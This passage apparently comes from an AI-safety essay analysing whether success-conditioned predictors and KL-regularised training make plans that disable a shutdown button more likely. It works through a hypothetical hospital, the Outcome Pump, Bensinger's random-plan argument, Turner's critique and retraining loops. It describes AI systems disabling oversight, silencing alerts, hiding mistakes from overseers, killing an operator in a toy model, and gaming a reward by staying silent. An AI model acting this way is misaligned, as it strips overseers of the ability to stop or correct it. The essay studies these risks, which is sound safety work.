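But the program can't choose what the operators do. If it carries out a plan that leaves the button alone, the operators in the real hospital still stop half of its jobs. Every predicted world contains a finished job, but the real success rate is 40.8%. Asking only for worlds in which oversight stays intact would remove the 2% of successes in which the button is disabled, but it wouldn't make the operators less likely to press the button.

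Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat this as a defect. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions, each of which the recorded player takes a third of the time. The first always pays 1. The second sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. A third of the records with a return of 1 come from the second action. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by taking the first. More data doesn't help, because the model already predicts the records correctly.

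Paster and colleagues also prove when this problem goes away. A model trained on unlimited data can reliably reach a goal if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

The hospital fails this test because conditioning on success lowers the chance of a press from 50% to zero for jobs with a working button. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting behaviour as "blind optimism about the dynamics", where "dynamics" means how the environment responds to an action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), return-conditioned training finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment.

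This optimism helps oversight by keeping the probability of disabling the button at 2%, because most of the successes the model predicts are ones where the operators happen not to press it. A reinforcement learning agent with the same information would disable the button every time, because its success rate would be 80% with the button disabled and 40% otherwise.

Methods that correct the optimism may remove this advantage. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, sorts the records into groups and trains the group labels to carry no information about how chance events turned out. It then replaces each record's actual return with the average return of its group. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 80% of the time, while a model conditioned on actual returns won about 60%, even with twenty times as much data. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes a related method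 that conditions only on what the actions control, and proves that the resulting policy achieves the return it was asked for. Gao and colleagues condition on an action's advantage, the amount by which its Q exceeds V.

If the hospital used a method like these, the user would ask for an average success rate of 80% instead of a single success. Only jobs with a disabled button average 80%, while the others average 40%. The model would then disable the button almost every time, even with the same records and the same 1% base probability. Part of the unreliability here came from the operators being able to stop the job, so a method that aims for the most reliable success counts their stops as bad luck and avoids plans that leave the button working. This isn't an argument against making plans more reliable in general.

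Real operators usually press the button because they have seen something they dislike, whereas in the Shutdown Game, Raymond D assumed that presses had nothing to do with how Player 1 played. Say that half of the hospital's ordinary plans are careful and half are careless, and that the operators stop 20% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. They still stop half of the jobs overall, and the probability of disabling the button after conditioning on success is still 2%. But conditioning now also raises the probability of a careful plan from 49.5% to 78%, and the real success rate goes from 40% to 55%. The program can reproduce this part of the past successes because it depends on the plan rather than on luck. Unfortunately, hiding mistakes also leads to fewer presses, so conditioning makes plans that do this more likely too.

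The records can also contain successes that depended on knowledge the program lacks. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, and always profits. A model trained only on records of the trades learns that buying and selling both lead to profit. It then chooses between them at random, predicts a profit either way, and makes a loss half the time. In the hospital, engineers might have suspended the stop script only after confirming by phone that nobody would need it. If the records omit those calls, suspending the script seems hardly ever to go wrong, and the program does it without calling anyone.

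### After the luck runs out

The difference between predicted and real luck is larger when the program asks for one step at a time. Russo distinguishes the states in successful records from the states the new policy reaches. Successful records contain both good actions and lucky responses from the environment, and a policy that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The two sets are the same in a deterministic environment, such as a language model writing out a plan, but differ once a program carries out the plan in a hospital where people can respond.

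A variant of the hospital example shows how much this matters. The operators now send a warning before they press the button, much as Raymond D's supervisor needs two successive actions. Half of the jobs get a warning. The operators then stop all but 1 in 8,000 of the warned jobs that still have a working button. In the records, nobody disabled the button before a warning, and 1% of those who got a warning disabled it afterwards. As before, a job that nobody stops succeeds 80% of the time.

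Almost all successes come from jobs that never got a warning. Only about 1% of successful records include disabling the button, so if the program samples one of these complete records and follows it as a fixed plan, the plan has about a 1% chance of including that step.

A program that asks for the next step every morning can't control whether it gets a warning, and it gets one in half of its real jobs. Among the recorded jobs that succeeded after a warning, about 99% had a disabled button. The program therefore disables the button in about 49% of all jobs, roughly a hundred times the base probability of 0.5%. The 1/V limit allows this increase because it applies to each state separately, where V is the probability of success from that state. At the start of the job, V is about 40%, so conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 2.5. After a warning, V is about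 0.8%, and the limit is more than 120.

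## Whether most successful plans disable oversight

The hospital calculations started from how often people had disabled the button in the past. Some writers on AI risk think such records hardly matter when the goal is hard enough, because almost any plan that achieves it will be dangerous. If so, asking for success would be enough to get a plan that removes oversight. Critics reply that "almost any plan" means nothing until we know what process picks the plans.

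### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an early version of the idea that doesn't involve a planner. Its Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and flips a coin, only histories where the coin lands heads survive. The pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets 99% of the histories with heads and 1% of those with tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. This is Bayes' rule, with the chance of escaping a reset in place of the chance of success.

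In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and can't reach their mother, who is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user sets it to favour histories in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump resets nearly every history in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them. The surviving history is one in which nobody managed to press the button, even though the pump has no desire to keep running.

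Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a device, because a safe wish would have to spell out everything the user cares about. In a 2024 note, he stressed that the story isn't about an AI. Its point is how much information human values contain, not that a machine couldn't predict them.

One reader objected that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. Firefighters get people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do, so the pump should usually produce a rescue. If the mother has a 30% chance of being rescued within 20 minutes and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion, then a wish for her to be 100 metres away in 20 minutes leads to the explosion in about 1 in 300,000 of the surviving histories. No rescuer can move her that far in five seconds, so if the user sets that time limit instead, an explosion is one of the few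 ways left to fulfil the wish.

The same reasoning applies to the Regret Button. After a rescue, the user doesn't want to press it, so ruling out a press changes very little. With the five-second target, almost every qualifying history would make the user want to press it, so ruling out a press makes histories with a falling beam more likely.

Other readers pointed out that the pump samples from physics, not from anybody's expectations. One thought that physics is close to deterministic over a few minutes, so even an early fire engine might be astronomically unlikely, and a bit of extra heat in the right place might be more likely. Another thought that corrupted pump sensors or a few nudged neurons in a firefighter's brain would be more likely still. They didn't settle this, but the second reader added that if a machine samples from a bizarre distribution and gives bizarre results, the machine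 may be at fault rather than the wish.

### Bensinger's random plan

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes a similar argument about plans. The example goal is a fast whole-brain emulation, which is a simulation of a human brain that runs quickly on a computer. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language, weighted by length.
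2. Assume we know only that carrying it out would produce the emulation.
3. A task this hard usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do many dangerous things.
4. The plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.
5. Human bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also a threat, since they could build a rival AI.
6. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

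Bensinger allows for exceptions but expects the vast majority of successful plans to disable oversight. On this view, the danger is "in the task itself" and depends little on whether the AI is an agent. Applying the argument about random plans to real AI also requires the claim that current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans look more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, also from 2023, Bensinger describes the real case as a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction. An error in one premise would therefore weaken the case without refuting it.

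Bensinger prefers to talk about dangerous plans instead of dangerous programs. A dangerous plan is still dangerous if people carry it out themselves, so having an AI recommend plans instead of executing them doesn't help much. This is easier to miss when talking about dangerous programs, because people tend to imagine a lion that can't hurt anyone while it stays in its cage. The argument wasn't written about predictors, but it applies to a predictor that returns plans, because that predictor is also recommending them.

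The claim that most successful plans avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that most of them kill everyone. Killing everyone would end oversight, but so would revoking a password, which takes far less effort. Most successful plans might therefore disable oversight even if hardly any of them killed anyone.

However, overseers threaten a plan only if they would stop it. Suppose the emulation project has a review board that can halt the work. If the board would approve most ways of building an emulation, removing the board adds little to a plan's chance of success. But if the third premise is true, the board has a reason to object, because its job is to catch technology that could do many dangerous things.

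### Whether short plans that succeed are dangerous

A commenter on Bensinger's essay doubted that weighting by length favours lethal plans. A lethal plan may have more variations that work, but a complete plan for taking over the world could take much longer to write down. A simpler, less reliable plan might still get more weight.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. The usual way to weight by length is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit (binary digit) in its description. Suppose that instructions for getting round the review board add k bits. Among successful plans, we then have

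odds of getting round the board = 2⁻ᵏ × (success rate if the plan gets round the board) / (success rate if it doesn't)

A step that doubles a plan's success rate makes up for one extra bit, but 30 extra bits, about four characters of text, make a plan a billion times less likely. If plans that leave the board in place succeed half the time, getting round the board can at most double the success rate, so plans that do this remain very rare. The fourth premise is therefore not enough by itself. For most successful plans to disable oversight, removing threats has to raise the success rate enormously, which is possible only if random plans that leave the board alone nearly always fail.

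Most successful plans might disable oversight. Suppose a plan must settle 50 yes-or-no details that don't affect the emulation but matter to the board, and the board halts the project unless it likes all 50 choices. A random plan satisfies the board once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. If one random plan in 2³⁰ gets around the board, such plans outnumber those that satisfy it by about a million to one. With only 20 such details, the plans that satisfy the board are more common by about a thousand to one. Yudkowsky's point about human values supports the first case, because people probably care about far more than 50 things that a random plan could get wrong.

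*The murderous shortcut* (2024) uses a toy model in which an AI has to build a tower by placing a brick at each of N steps. At each step, the AI places a normal brick with probability 1/4 and a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the human operator and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. The model then conditions on the tower being finished.

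If wobbly bricks are acceptable, killing the operator is just one more way to place a brick, and it remains unlikely until the tower takes around 10²⁰ steps. The result is very different if the operator knocks the tower over whenever the AI places a wobbly brick. Killing the operator then makes wobbly bricks usable at every later step, which doubles the number of ways to carry on each time. Where p is the chance of pressing the button at each step, the odds that the operator dies are approximately

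4p × (2ᴺ − 1) to 1

With p at 10⁻²⁰, the operator's death becomes more likely than not at 65 steps and is over 99% likely by 75. For a tower of 1,000 steps, p would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep the operator safe, and no training could achieve that. Locking the operator out of the room would have the same effect on the tower as the operator's death.

A tiny base probability protects the overseers against a step that helps only once, but not against one that makes every later step easier. *The murderous shortcut* describes its own result as interesting more than directly concerning, since the model leaves out a lot. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI places as many wobbly bricks as normal ones even while the operator is watching. If 99% of its bricks were normal, the operator's death would become more likely than not at about 4,000 steps instead of 65, because a planner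 that already does what its overseers want gains much less from removing them.

Another commenter agreed that most short successful plans would be catastrophic, but mainly because they would amount to "run this strange program and do what it says", and the program would turn out to be a very capable AI. The commenter thought this made the argument look nearly circular, and doubted that we can learn much from such plans about how AI will go in practice. Bensinger answered that an AI in the middle only adds a step to the explanation. That seems right for random plans, but the added step makes the argument less informative about a predictor, which would output such a plan only if it expected somebody in the predicted world to do such a thing.

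### Plans that people would make

People have carried out many plans, and none has killed everyone. One commenter noted that the builders of the first atomic bomb first checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The commenter argued that "pushbutton science" with no reviews would be dangerous because it leaves out what makes human science safe. If so, oversight is a normal part of how people succeed at hard things, and predicted human plans should include it.

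Bensinger thinks human plans are a misleading guide to AI plans, because humans share most of their values and ways of thinking, while AI systems will come from new distributions. The researcher Quintin Pope objected that we can describe any planning process, including the human one, as random sampling from some distribution. To reach Bensinger's conclusion, we'd need to know which distribution an AI has and how it differs from ours. Another commenter asked whether any difference would be enough, and Pope argued that it wouldn't. People's brains also differ, sometimes drastically, as in patients whose two hemispheres have been separated, and they don't end up with alien values. Training on human data should also bring a model's plans closer to human ones.

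Part of this exchange was about how "weighted by length" relates to neural networks. Training does seem to favour simple networks, but as one participant said, a preference for simple models of the world is very different from a preference for short plans. A simple, accurate model of how engineers work will output long, detailed plans that include meetings.

Bensinger anticipated the idea of imitating humans. He argued that a system that could imitate people well enough to produce a whole-brain emulation would probably be "a relatively complex and alien optimization process" and not a human with some noise added. This is a good reason not to assume that the predictor thinks like a person, but a weaker reason to expect its plans to be alien. A weather model doesn't work the way the atmosphere does, yet its forecasts resemble real weather. Similarly, as long as the predictor is accurate, its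 plans resemble those of the people it predicts, however alien its workings. Alien plans become a concern again when requests are so far from the training data that nobody can tell whether the predictor is accurate.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI that imitates humans well probably wouldn't take total control over humanity. No human has ever done this, so an AI that did would be a very poor imitation. They also criticise the premise that most goals are best achieved by first taking complete control. That premise is more plausible for long-term goals than for short-term ones, such as predicting the next action accurately.

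This defence is somewhat weaker for a success-conditioned plan to disable oversight. Cohen and Hutter discuss a model that imitates what humans do, whereas a success-conditioned model samples from the small share of human histories that reached an extraordinary goal. Also, although nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, plenty of people have hidden a problem from their boss until it was too late to cancel the project, and an excellent imitator of humans would sometimes do the same.

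A commenter on Bensinger's essay argued that users would ask a predictor how a human would do X, rather than ask it to do X, and then follow the predicted plan. The commenter noted that such plans differ greatly from the full set of plans for doing X, so somebody would have to show that these plans in particular tend to be dangerous.

### Turner's two kinds of convergence

The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, whose doctoral work was on why AI systems might seek power, criticised the whole approach in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). Turner thinks that people have been mixing up two claims:

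- Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals an AI might have would give it reasons for similar actions, such as seeking power. "Most" refers to goals.
- Success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most plans which achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. "Most" refers to plans.

Bensinger uses the first name but argues for the second claim. Only the second claim could apply directly to a predictor, since a predictor has no goals to count.

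Turner argues that both claims depend on "AI psychology", meaning anything that affects how the AI decides what to do next. This is an odd term for a predictor. One commenter suggested that Turner meant the prior over policies, or how likely each way of behaving is to begin with, and for a predictor that is the base probability.

In Turner's view, the world determines which plans are available and how well each would work. If a person has a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other, no psychology will let them eat both. But something still has to choose among the plans that are possible. People who locate the danger in the task often assume, without saying so, that the planner picks whatever is most likely to work:

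f(Plans) = the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

A second planner might choose only among safe plans and accept a lower chance of success. Turner calls the difference between the two planners' success rates the alignment tax. The size of the tax is a fact about the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower success rate depends on the AI. The danger comes from the task itself if no safe plan exists, as with the goal of torturing everyone forever, but entirely from how the AI chooses if safe plans are easy to find.

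In the hospital example, the tax is 40 percentage points for every system when the operators stop half of the jobs. But a planner that always picks the most successful plan, a planner restricted to safe plans and a predictor conditioned on success would disable the button at very different rates.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates his objection about agents with many goals by saying that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. For a predictor, the corresponding mistake would be to assume that if disabling the button is useful, the people it predicts would have disabled it.

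Bensinger did specify how to pick the plan, by length and success. Turner objects that this specification is itself an assumption about how AI systems choose plans, and that it skips the debate about what those systems will be like. An AI that dislikes lying would choose a different plan from one that hates people. In the essay, Turner doesn't argue that advanced AI will be safe, and he leaves room for a weaker conjecture that optimising hard for success tends to produce systems that select dangerous plans, in large part because unsafe plans are so numerous.

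### The gas-container reply

A commenter on Turner's essay conceded that an AI's design matters in principle, but thought a crude count could still explain what happens in practice. The commenter's analogy was two equal containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door hoping to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left will fail, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put that many there. With only 10,000 particles, fewer than 1 in 10²³ arrangements do. In principle, someone could track every particle and open and shut the door to let them through in only one direction, but that possibility doesn't make the count a bad explanation.

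The commenter suggested that random programs might be similar. If most programs that lead to a mind-uploading device also kill humanity, this could be basically the right explanation for why a particular AI's attempt goes badly. The commenter had no firm view on whether it is, but found the claim interesting, and thought the response "an AI could in principle choose differently" was less interesting.

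Turner disagreed somewhat, arguing that whatever is true of most programs, it is wrong to say that the problem lies in the set of programs rather than in how we generate a distribution over them. Turner added that how much the AI's psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter replied that people quite reasonably make the kind of claim Turner rejected about gas, at least as a first explanation, and that the discussion had not yet settled whether plans are like gas.

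The disagreement seems to be over whether changing the selection process changes the answer. Nearly all ordinary ways of closing a door are unrelated to where the particles are, so they all give the same result, and the count predicts it. Human planning is more like the device that tracks particles, because people who plan a large project usually consider whether a regulator, a funder or a colleague would object, and change the plan if so. Counting possible plans is therefore a poor first explanation of what humans do. It could be a good one for an AI trained only on whether it succeeded, which is close to Turner's weaker conjecture.

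### Three distributions for one goal

Suppose again that the goal is a fast whole-brain emulation and that a review board can halt the project. Let b be the share of plans that get round the board before anyone asks for success. Such plans make up most of the successful ones only if getting round the board multiplies the success rate by more than (1 − b)/b. If b is 1 in 10,000, for example, the success rate has to rise about 10,000-fold. This condition means something different for each source of plans:

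| Source of the plan | What determines b | What must hold for most successful plans to get round the board |
|---|---|---|
| Random plans weighted by length | How many bits it takes to describe getting round the board | The board would halt nearly every random plan that left it in place |
| Plans people have written | How often people put such a step in writing | Written plans that leave the board in place almost never work |
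| A predictor's forecast of what real actors do | How often real actors do it, written down or not | In most worlds with an emulation, the board was a serious obstacle and somebody got round it |

The condition is plausible for random plans. A random plan that happens to produce an emulation was never adjusted to satisfy a review board, so the board would find a lot to object to. Bensinger may well be right about this distribution, but no existing method of building AI draws plans from it.

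For written plans, b is probably very small. People write plans to get money and permission, so they seldom include a step for deceiving the board that will read them. However, only plans that would work count. If nearly all the written plans for an emulation would fail, a few unusual ones could make up most of the successes. Those might be unusual in how they treat the board, but it seems at least as likely that they would have a better scanning method. If none would work, the records contain no successful plans, and the predictor has to extrapolate.

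A forecast of real actors includes things people do but don't write down, such as reporting good results to the board early and bad results late. This makes b larger than it is for written plans. The forecast also includes the board's behaviour. In many of the predicted worlds, the board may have approved the project or been too busy to look at it closely, so nobody needed to bypass it.

The actors needn't be human either, since a predictor can end up reproducing the output of another AI. The share of successes that involve getting round the board is an average over the kinds of actor:

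P(gets round the board | success) = Σ P(actor | success) × P(gets round the board | actor, success)

Suppose human teams account for 90% of the predicted successes and bypass the board in 2% of them, while AI systems account for the other 10% and bypass it in 60%. Then 7.8% of all predicted successes bypass the board. If AI systems account for 90% of the successes instead, the figure rises to about 54%, even though neither group behaves differently. Bensinger's conclusion could therefore be true of a predictor's forecast, but to show that, we would need evidence about who achieves such goals and how they treat their overseers, which counting the possible plans doesn't provide.

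## How high targets and repeated training strengthen the effect

So far the hospital has asked for success once, and each job has either succeeded or failed. Many systems use a score instead, so someone has to choose what score to ask for. Developers also often retrain a model on its own best outputs. Asking for a high score or retraining in this way can make disabling the button much more likely than a single request for success does.

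### Three rules for choosing a target

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* lists three ways to ask a decision transformer for a high return:

- Fixed return: the user picks a return they would be happy with, such as 100, and asks for it every time.
- Percentile: the user asks for a return at, say, the 95th percentile of past returns, and raises the target as returns improve. This makes the model a kind of quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best one.
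- Exponential weighting: the model can produce anything it predicts, but each sequence gets extra weight proportional to the exponential of its reward. A program can do this by drawing a return R with probability proportional to P(R) × exp(R) and then asking the model for that return.

The essay favors the percentile rule over exponential weighting because exponential weighting makes an action with a very high reward likely even if it was rare in the training data.

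Suppose the hospital scores its jobs out of 100. In the records, 95% of jobs score 50 and almost all the rest score 80. One job in a million involves disabling the button and scores 100. With exponential weighting, each job is weighted by exp(score/β), where β is a number the user sets. A smaller β gives high-scoring jobs more weight relative to the others.

| Target | Probability of disabling the button |
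|---|---|
| A score of exactly 80 | 0 |
| The top 5% of scores | 1 in 50,000 |
| Exponential weights, β = 10 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Exponential weights, β = 2 | 31% |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 99.99% |
| A score of exactly 100 | 100% |

Only the percentile rule lets the user set a limit in advance on how much a plan's probability can increase. Asking for the top 5% can multiply that probability by at most 20, however well the plan works. Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of one plan against another by exp(difference in score/β), which can be very large. Asking for a fixed return can multiply a plan's probability by at most one divided by the share of jobs that got that return.

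If ordinary jobs often reach the fixed return, conditioning on it usually favors shutdown-avoiding plans the least of the three methods, and exponential weighting with a small β favors them the most. But in the worst case a fixed return is the most dangerous, because a user who asks for a return of 100 may not know that only jobs with a disabled shutdown button score 100.

The percentile rule's limit applies to whatever the program samples at once. If it samples a whole three-week plan, no plan becomes more than 20 times as likely, but if it samples each step from the top 5% of steps, a pair of steps can become 400 times as likely. One commenter on the essay made a similar point about quantilizers, that actions can each look human and still add up to a long-term policy no human would follow.

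### Exponential weights and reinforcement learning

Exponential weighting is closely related to the way developers train chatbots. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the problem that plain reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards producing only the single highest-scoring text. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model:

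objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original predictor, π is the new policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The policy that maximises this objective is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential weighting. To see why it is the best policy, rearrange the formula to r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z and put that in place of the reward. The objective becomes

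β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. So a predictor with exponential weights and an agent trained with this penalty have the same target probabilities, including for plans that disable the button.

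The match is exact when the output alone determines the reward, as when somebody scores a text. It breaks down in the hospital, where luck also affects the reward. Suppose the operators stop half of the jobs, a success counts as 1 and β is 0.1. Reinforcement learning compares the average success rates, which are 80% with the button disabled and 40% without. It multiplies the odds of disabling by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability from 1% to about 36%. Exponential weights on the recorded outcomes raise it only to about 2%, because they give full weight to jobs that succeeded with the button enabled only because nobody happened to press it.

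Some developers leave out the penalty and just stop training early. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the exact result holds in that case, but they suspect the difference matters little in practice. In experiments they cite, models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the measured reward at the same distance from the original model, but did no better at what people really wanted.

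### Whether staying close to a predictor is enough

A limit on KL divergence gives more protection against a plan when the predictor assigns that plan a lower probability. To follow a plan with certainty, an agent needs a divergence of ln(1/p) nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), where p is the probability the predictor gives that plan. Disabling the button requires 4.6 nats if p is 1% and 13.8 nats if p is one in a million. The predictor's estimate may be much higher than the rate at which people really disable buttons.

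Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how large this gap can get. They consider an ideal Bayesian predictor that has learned from the actions of trusted people. For every hypothesis about how these people behave, the predictor must also give some weight to a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Records from before E fit both equally well. The variant is less likely only because it takes longer to describe, and if its description is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

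An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to a policy with nearly the maximum reward, at a total cost of at most Δ bits:

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. U is the reward function, vξ is the value the agent aims for multiplied by the predictor's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. This limit has no term for how safely the trusted people behaved or for the amount of data. More data does leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

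For the hospital, E could be the first transfer to run on 29 February. The predictor will assign most of its probability to engineers treating the stop button as usual, but some to their doing something else. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an engineer disabling the button that day, although none has ever done so. If the operators let only 1 in 8,000 jobs run, conditioning on success is enough to raise that probability to about 44%.

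Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another model scored how positive the student sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. A fixed KL budget limited how far the agent could depart from Mixtral's own predictions over the whole conversation.

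With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The agent used most of this budget in the first few turns, since after several silences a model predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only some of the time. But 10 nats should allow only behaviour that occurs in at least about 1 in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that teachers in the training data were silent that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral's better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget didn't reduce the silence.

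The experiment supports the claim that a policy can stay close to a predictor while being much further from the people the predictor imitates. It doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are simple, which the theoretical argument relies on. The behavior in the experiment, a teacher staying silent, is also rude but not dangerous, and nobody can run the theorem's ideal predictor.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A pessimistic predictor would give each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible hypothesis, and the system would assign the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the trusted people never disable the button and the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the predictor gives disabling it a probability of zero. Building such a predictor at a useful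 scale is an open problem.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, even though they moved a long way from the original model. These tests measured output quality, not oversight, but they also suggest that distance from a predictor is a poor measure of how badly a system will behave.

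### Targets above anything in the records

High targets can produce poor results even when some records reach them. In Russo's example of 100 slot machine arms, one reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or close to 1. A fairly high target selects the reliable arm. If the target is too high, though, the volatile arms reach it more often than the reliable one, and the average payout falls below what random choice would earn. In the hospital, a very high target could similarly favour a plan that skips the backups and occasionally finishes exceptionally fast.

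When the target is above every recorded return, the result depends on how the model generalises. The two sides of the Shutdown Game debate disagreed about whether the model would then disconnect the button. Nobody seems to have tested this, but several groups have tested whether sequence models achieve the returns they are conditioned on.

Ordinary decision transformers often barely respond to the target return. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested seven target returns spaced evenly between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of the training records. They ran each of three trained models 100 times per target on simulated robots. In one four-legged robot task, the standard model overshot every target. Inside the model, the target return influenced the next action much less than the robot's observations did.

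Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the model so that its output had to depend on the requested return. This reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 44.6% on the robot tasks and 65.5% on Atari games. The redesign made almost no difference on halfcheetah-medium, a dataset from a running robot in which nearly all the returns are similar. The gap there fell from 36.9 to 36.3 points, on a scale where targets ran from 0 to 100.

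Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, tested targets beyond the data by deleting the best runs from a hopping robot's records and then setting target returns above that of the best remaining run. The standard decision transformer couldn't reliably reach these targets. Their own model, Doctor, generates up to 300 candidate actions for returns near the target, estimates the return each would lead to and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the target. Its returns continued to follow the target somewhat beyond the best remaining run.

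Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, reduced the error much further with Q-ALIGN DT. Their training method penalises the model whenever a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. They tested targets across each robot's whole range of returns, and the error averaged 9.0 points over nine datasets, compared with 21.4 for the standard decision transformer and 18.6 for the redesign by Tanaka and colleagues.

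On halfcheetah-medium, the standard model's error was 29 points, about the same as if the robot had scored 43 at every target. Given a high target return, Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3, while the best run in the halfcheetah-medium records scored 45.0 by Pei and colleagues' figures. Yang and Zhang prove, under idealised assumptions, that as the target grows without limit, their model takes the action with the highest estimated value.

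Both sides of the Shutdown Game dispute may therefore be right, but about different models. A standard decision transformer given an impossible target score will often behave roughly as usual, so a rare action stays rare. A model like Q-ALIGN DT would disconnect the button whenever it estimated a higher value for doing so, much as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would. The standard model's protection comes from its failure to follow the request, and researchers are working to fix that failure.

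Higher targets can also bring more side effects. Pei and colleagues tested Doctor on simulated patients with targets of 40% and 80% of the best recorded return. Compared with a model that just imitated the recorded treatments, the 40% target raised the average return by 22% and reduced adverse events by 52%, while the 80% target raised the return by 65% but reduced adverse events by only 40%.

### Retraining on successes

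An online decision transformer adds its own runs to its training data. Each training round starts from the behaviour the previous round produced, so even small increases in the probability of disabling the button can add up.

Brun and Sun proved where this process ends if developers repeat exact success conditioning indefinitely, a question that Russo had left open:

V_k(s) → V\*(s) as k → ∞

V_k(s) is the chance of success from state s after k rounds, and V\*(s) is the best chance available to any policy that uses only actions with a nonzero base probability. The theorem also covers scores, with the expected total reward in place of the chance of success. It assumes finitely many states and actions, some initial chance of success from every state, and a few technical conditions. If disabling the button gives the best chance of success and has a nonzero base probability, repetition will eventually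 make it the usual choice.

With a single choice, each round multiplies the odds of disabling by the ratio of the two success rates. When the operators stop half of the jobs, the ratio is 2:

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of disabling the button |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

A single round of training mostly selects jobs that went well by luck. Because the habit of disabling the button carries over to the next round and luck doesn't, repeated training strengthens the habit.

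A low base probability only delays this. If the probability of disabling starts at one in a million instead of 1%, it takes 20 rounds of training to pass 50% instead of 7. A small advantage delays it for longer. In the Shutdown Game, one round barely changes the probability of disconnecting the button, so it takes 458 rounds to get from 1% to above 50%, assuming that disconnecting affects play only by preventing a press.

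The first round can also be misleading, because it can make a shutdown-avoiding plan less likely even when later rounds make it more likely. Suppose removing the operators' permission to run the stop script works only if the program also silences an alert. Suppose also that 1% of recorded jobs remove the permission, and only a tenth of those silence the alert. With the same success rates of 80% and 40%, the first round lowers the probability of removing the permission from 1% to 0.2%. But every successful job that removed the permission also silenced the alert, so from then on, whenever the program removes the permission, it silences the alert too. The odds of removing the permission then double every round, and the probability passes 50% after the tenth.

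The theorem assumes that developers know the exact success rates. In practice, 10,000 jobs will probably contain no example of an action with a base probability of one in a million, so training has nothing to reinforce. This limits the effect, but less so as the number of runs grows.

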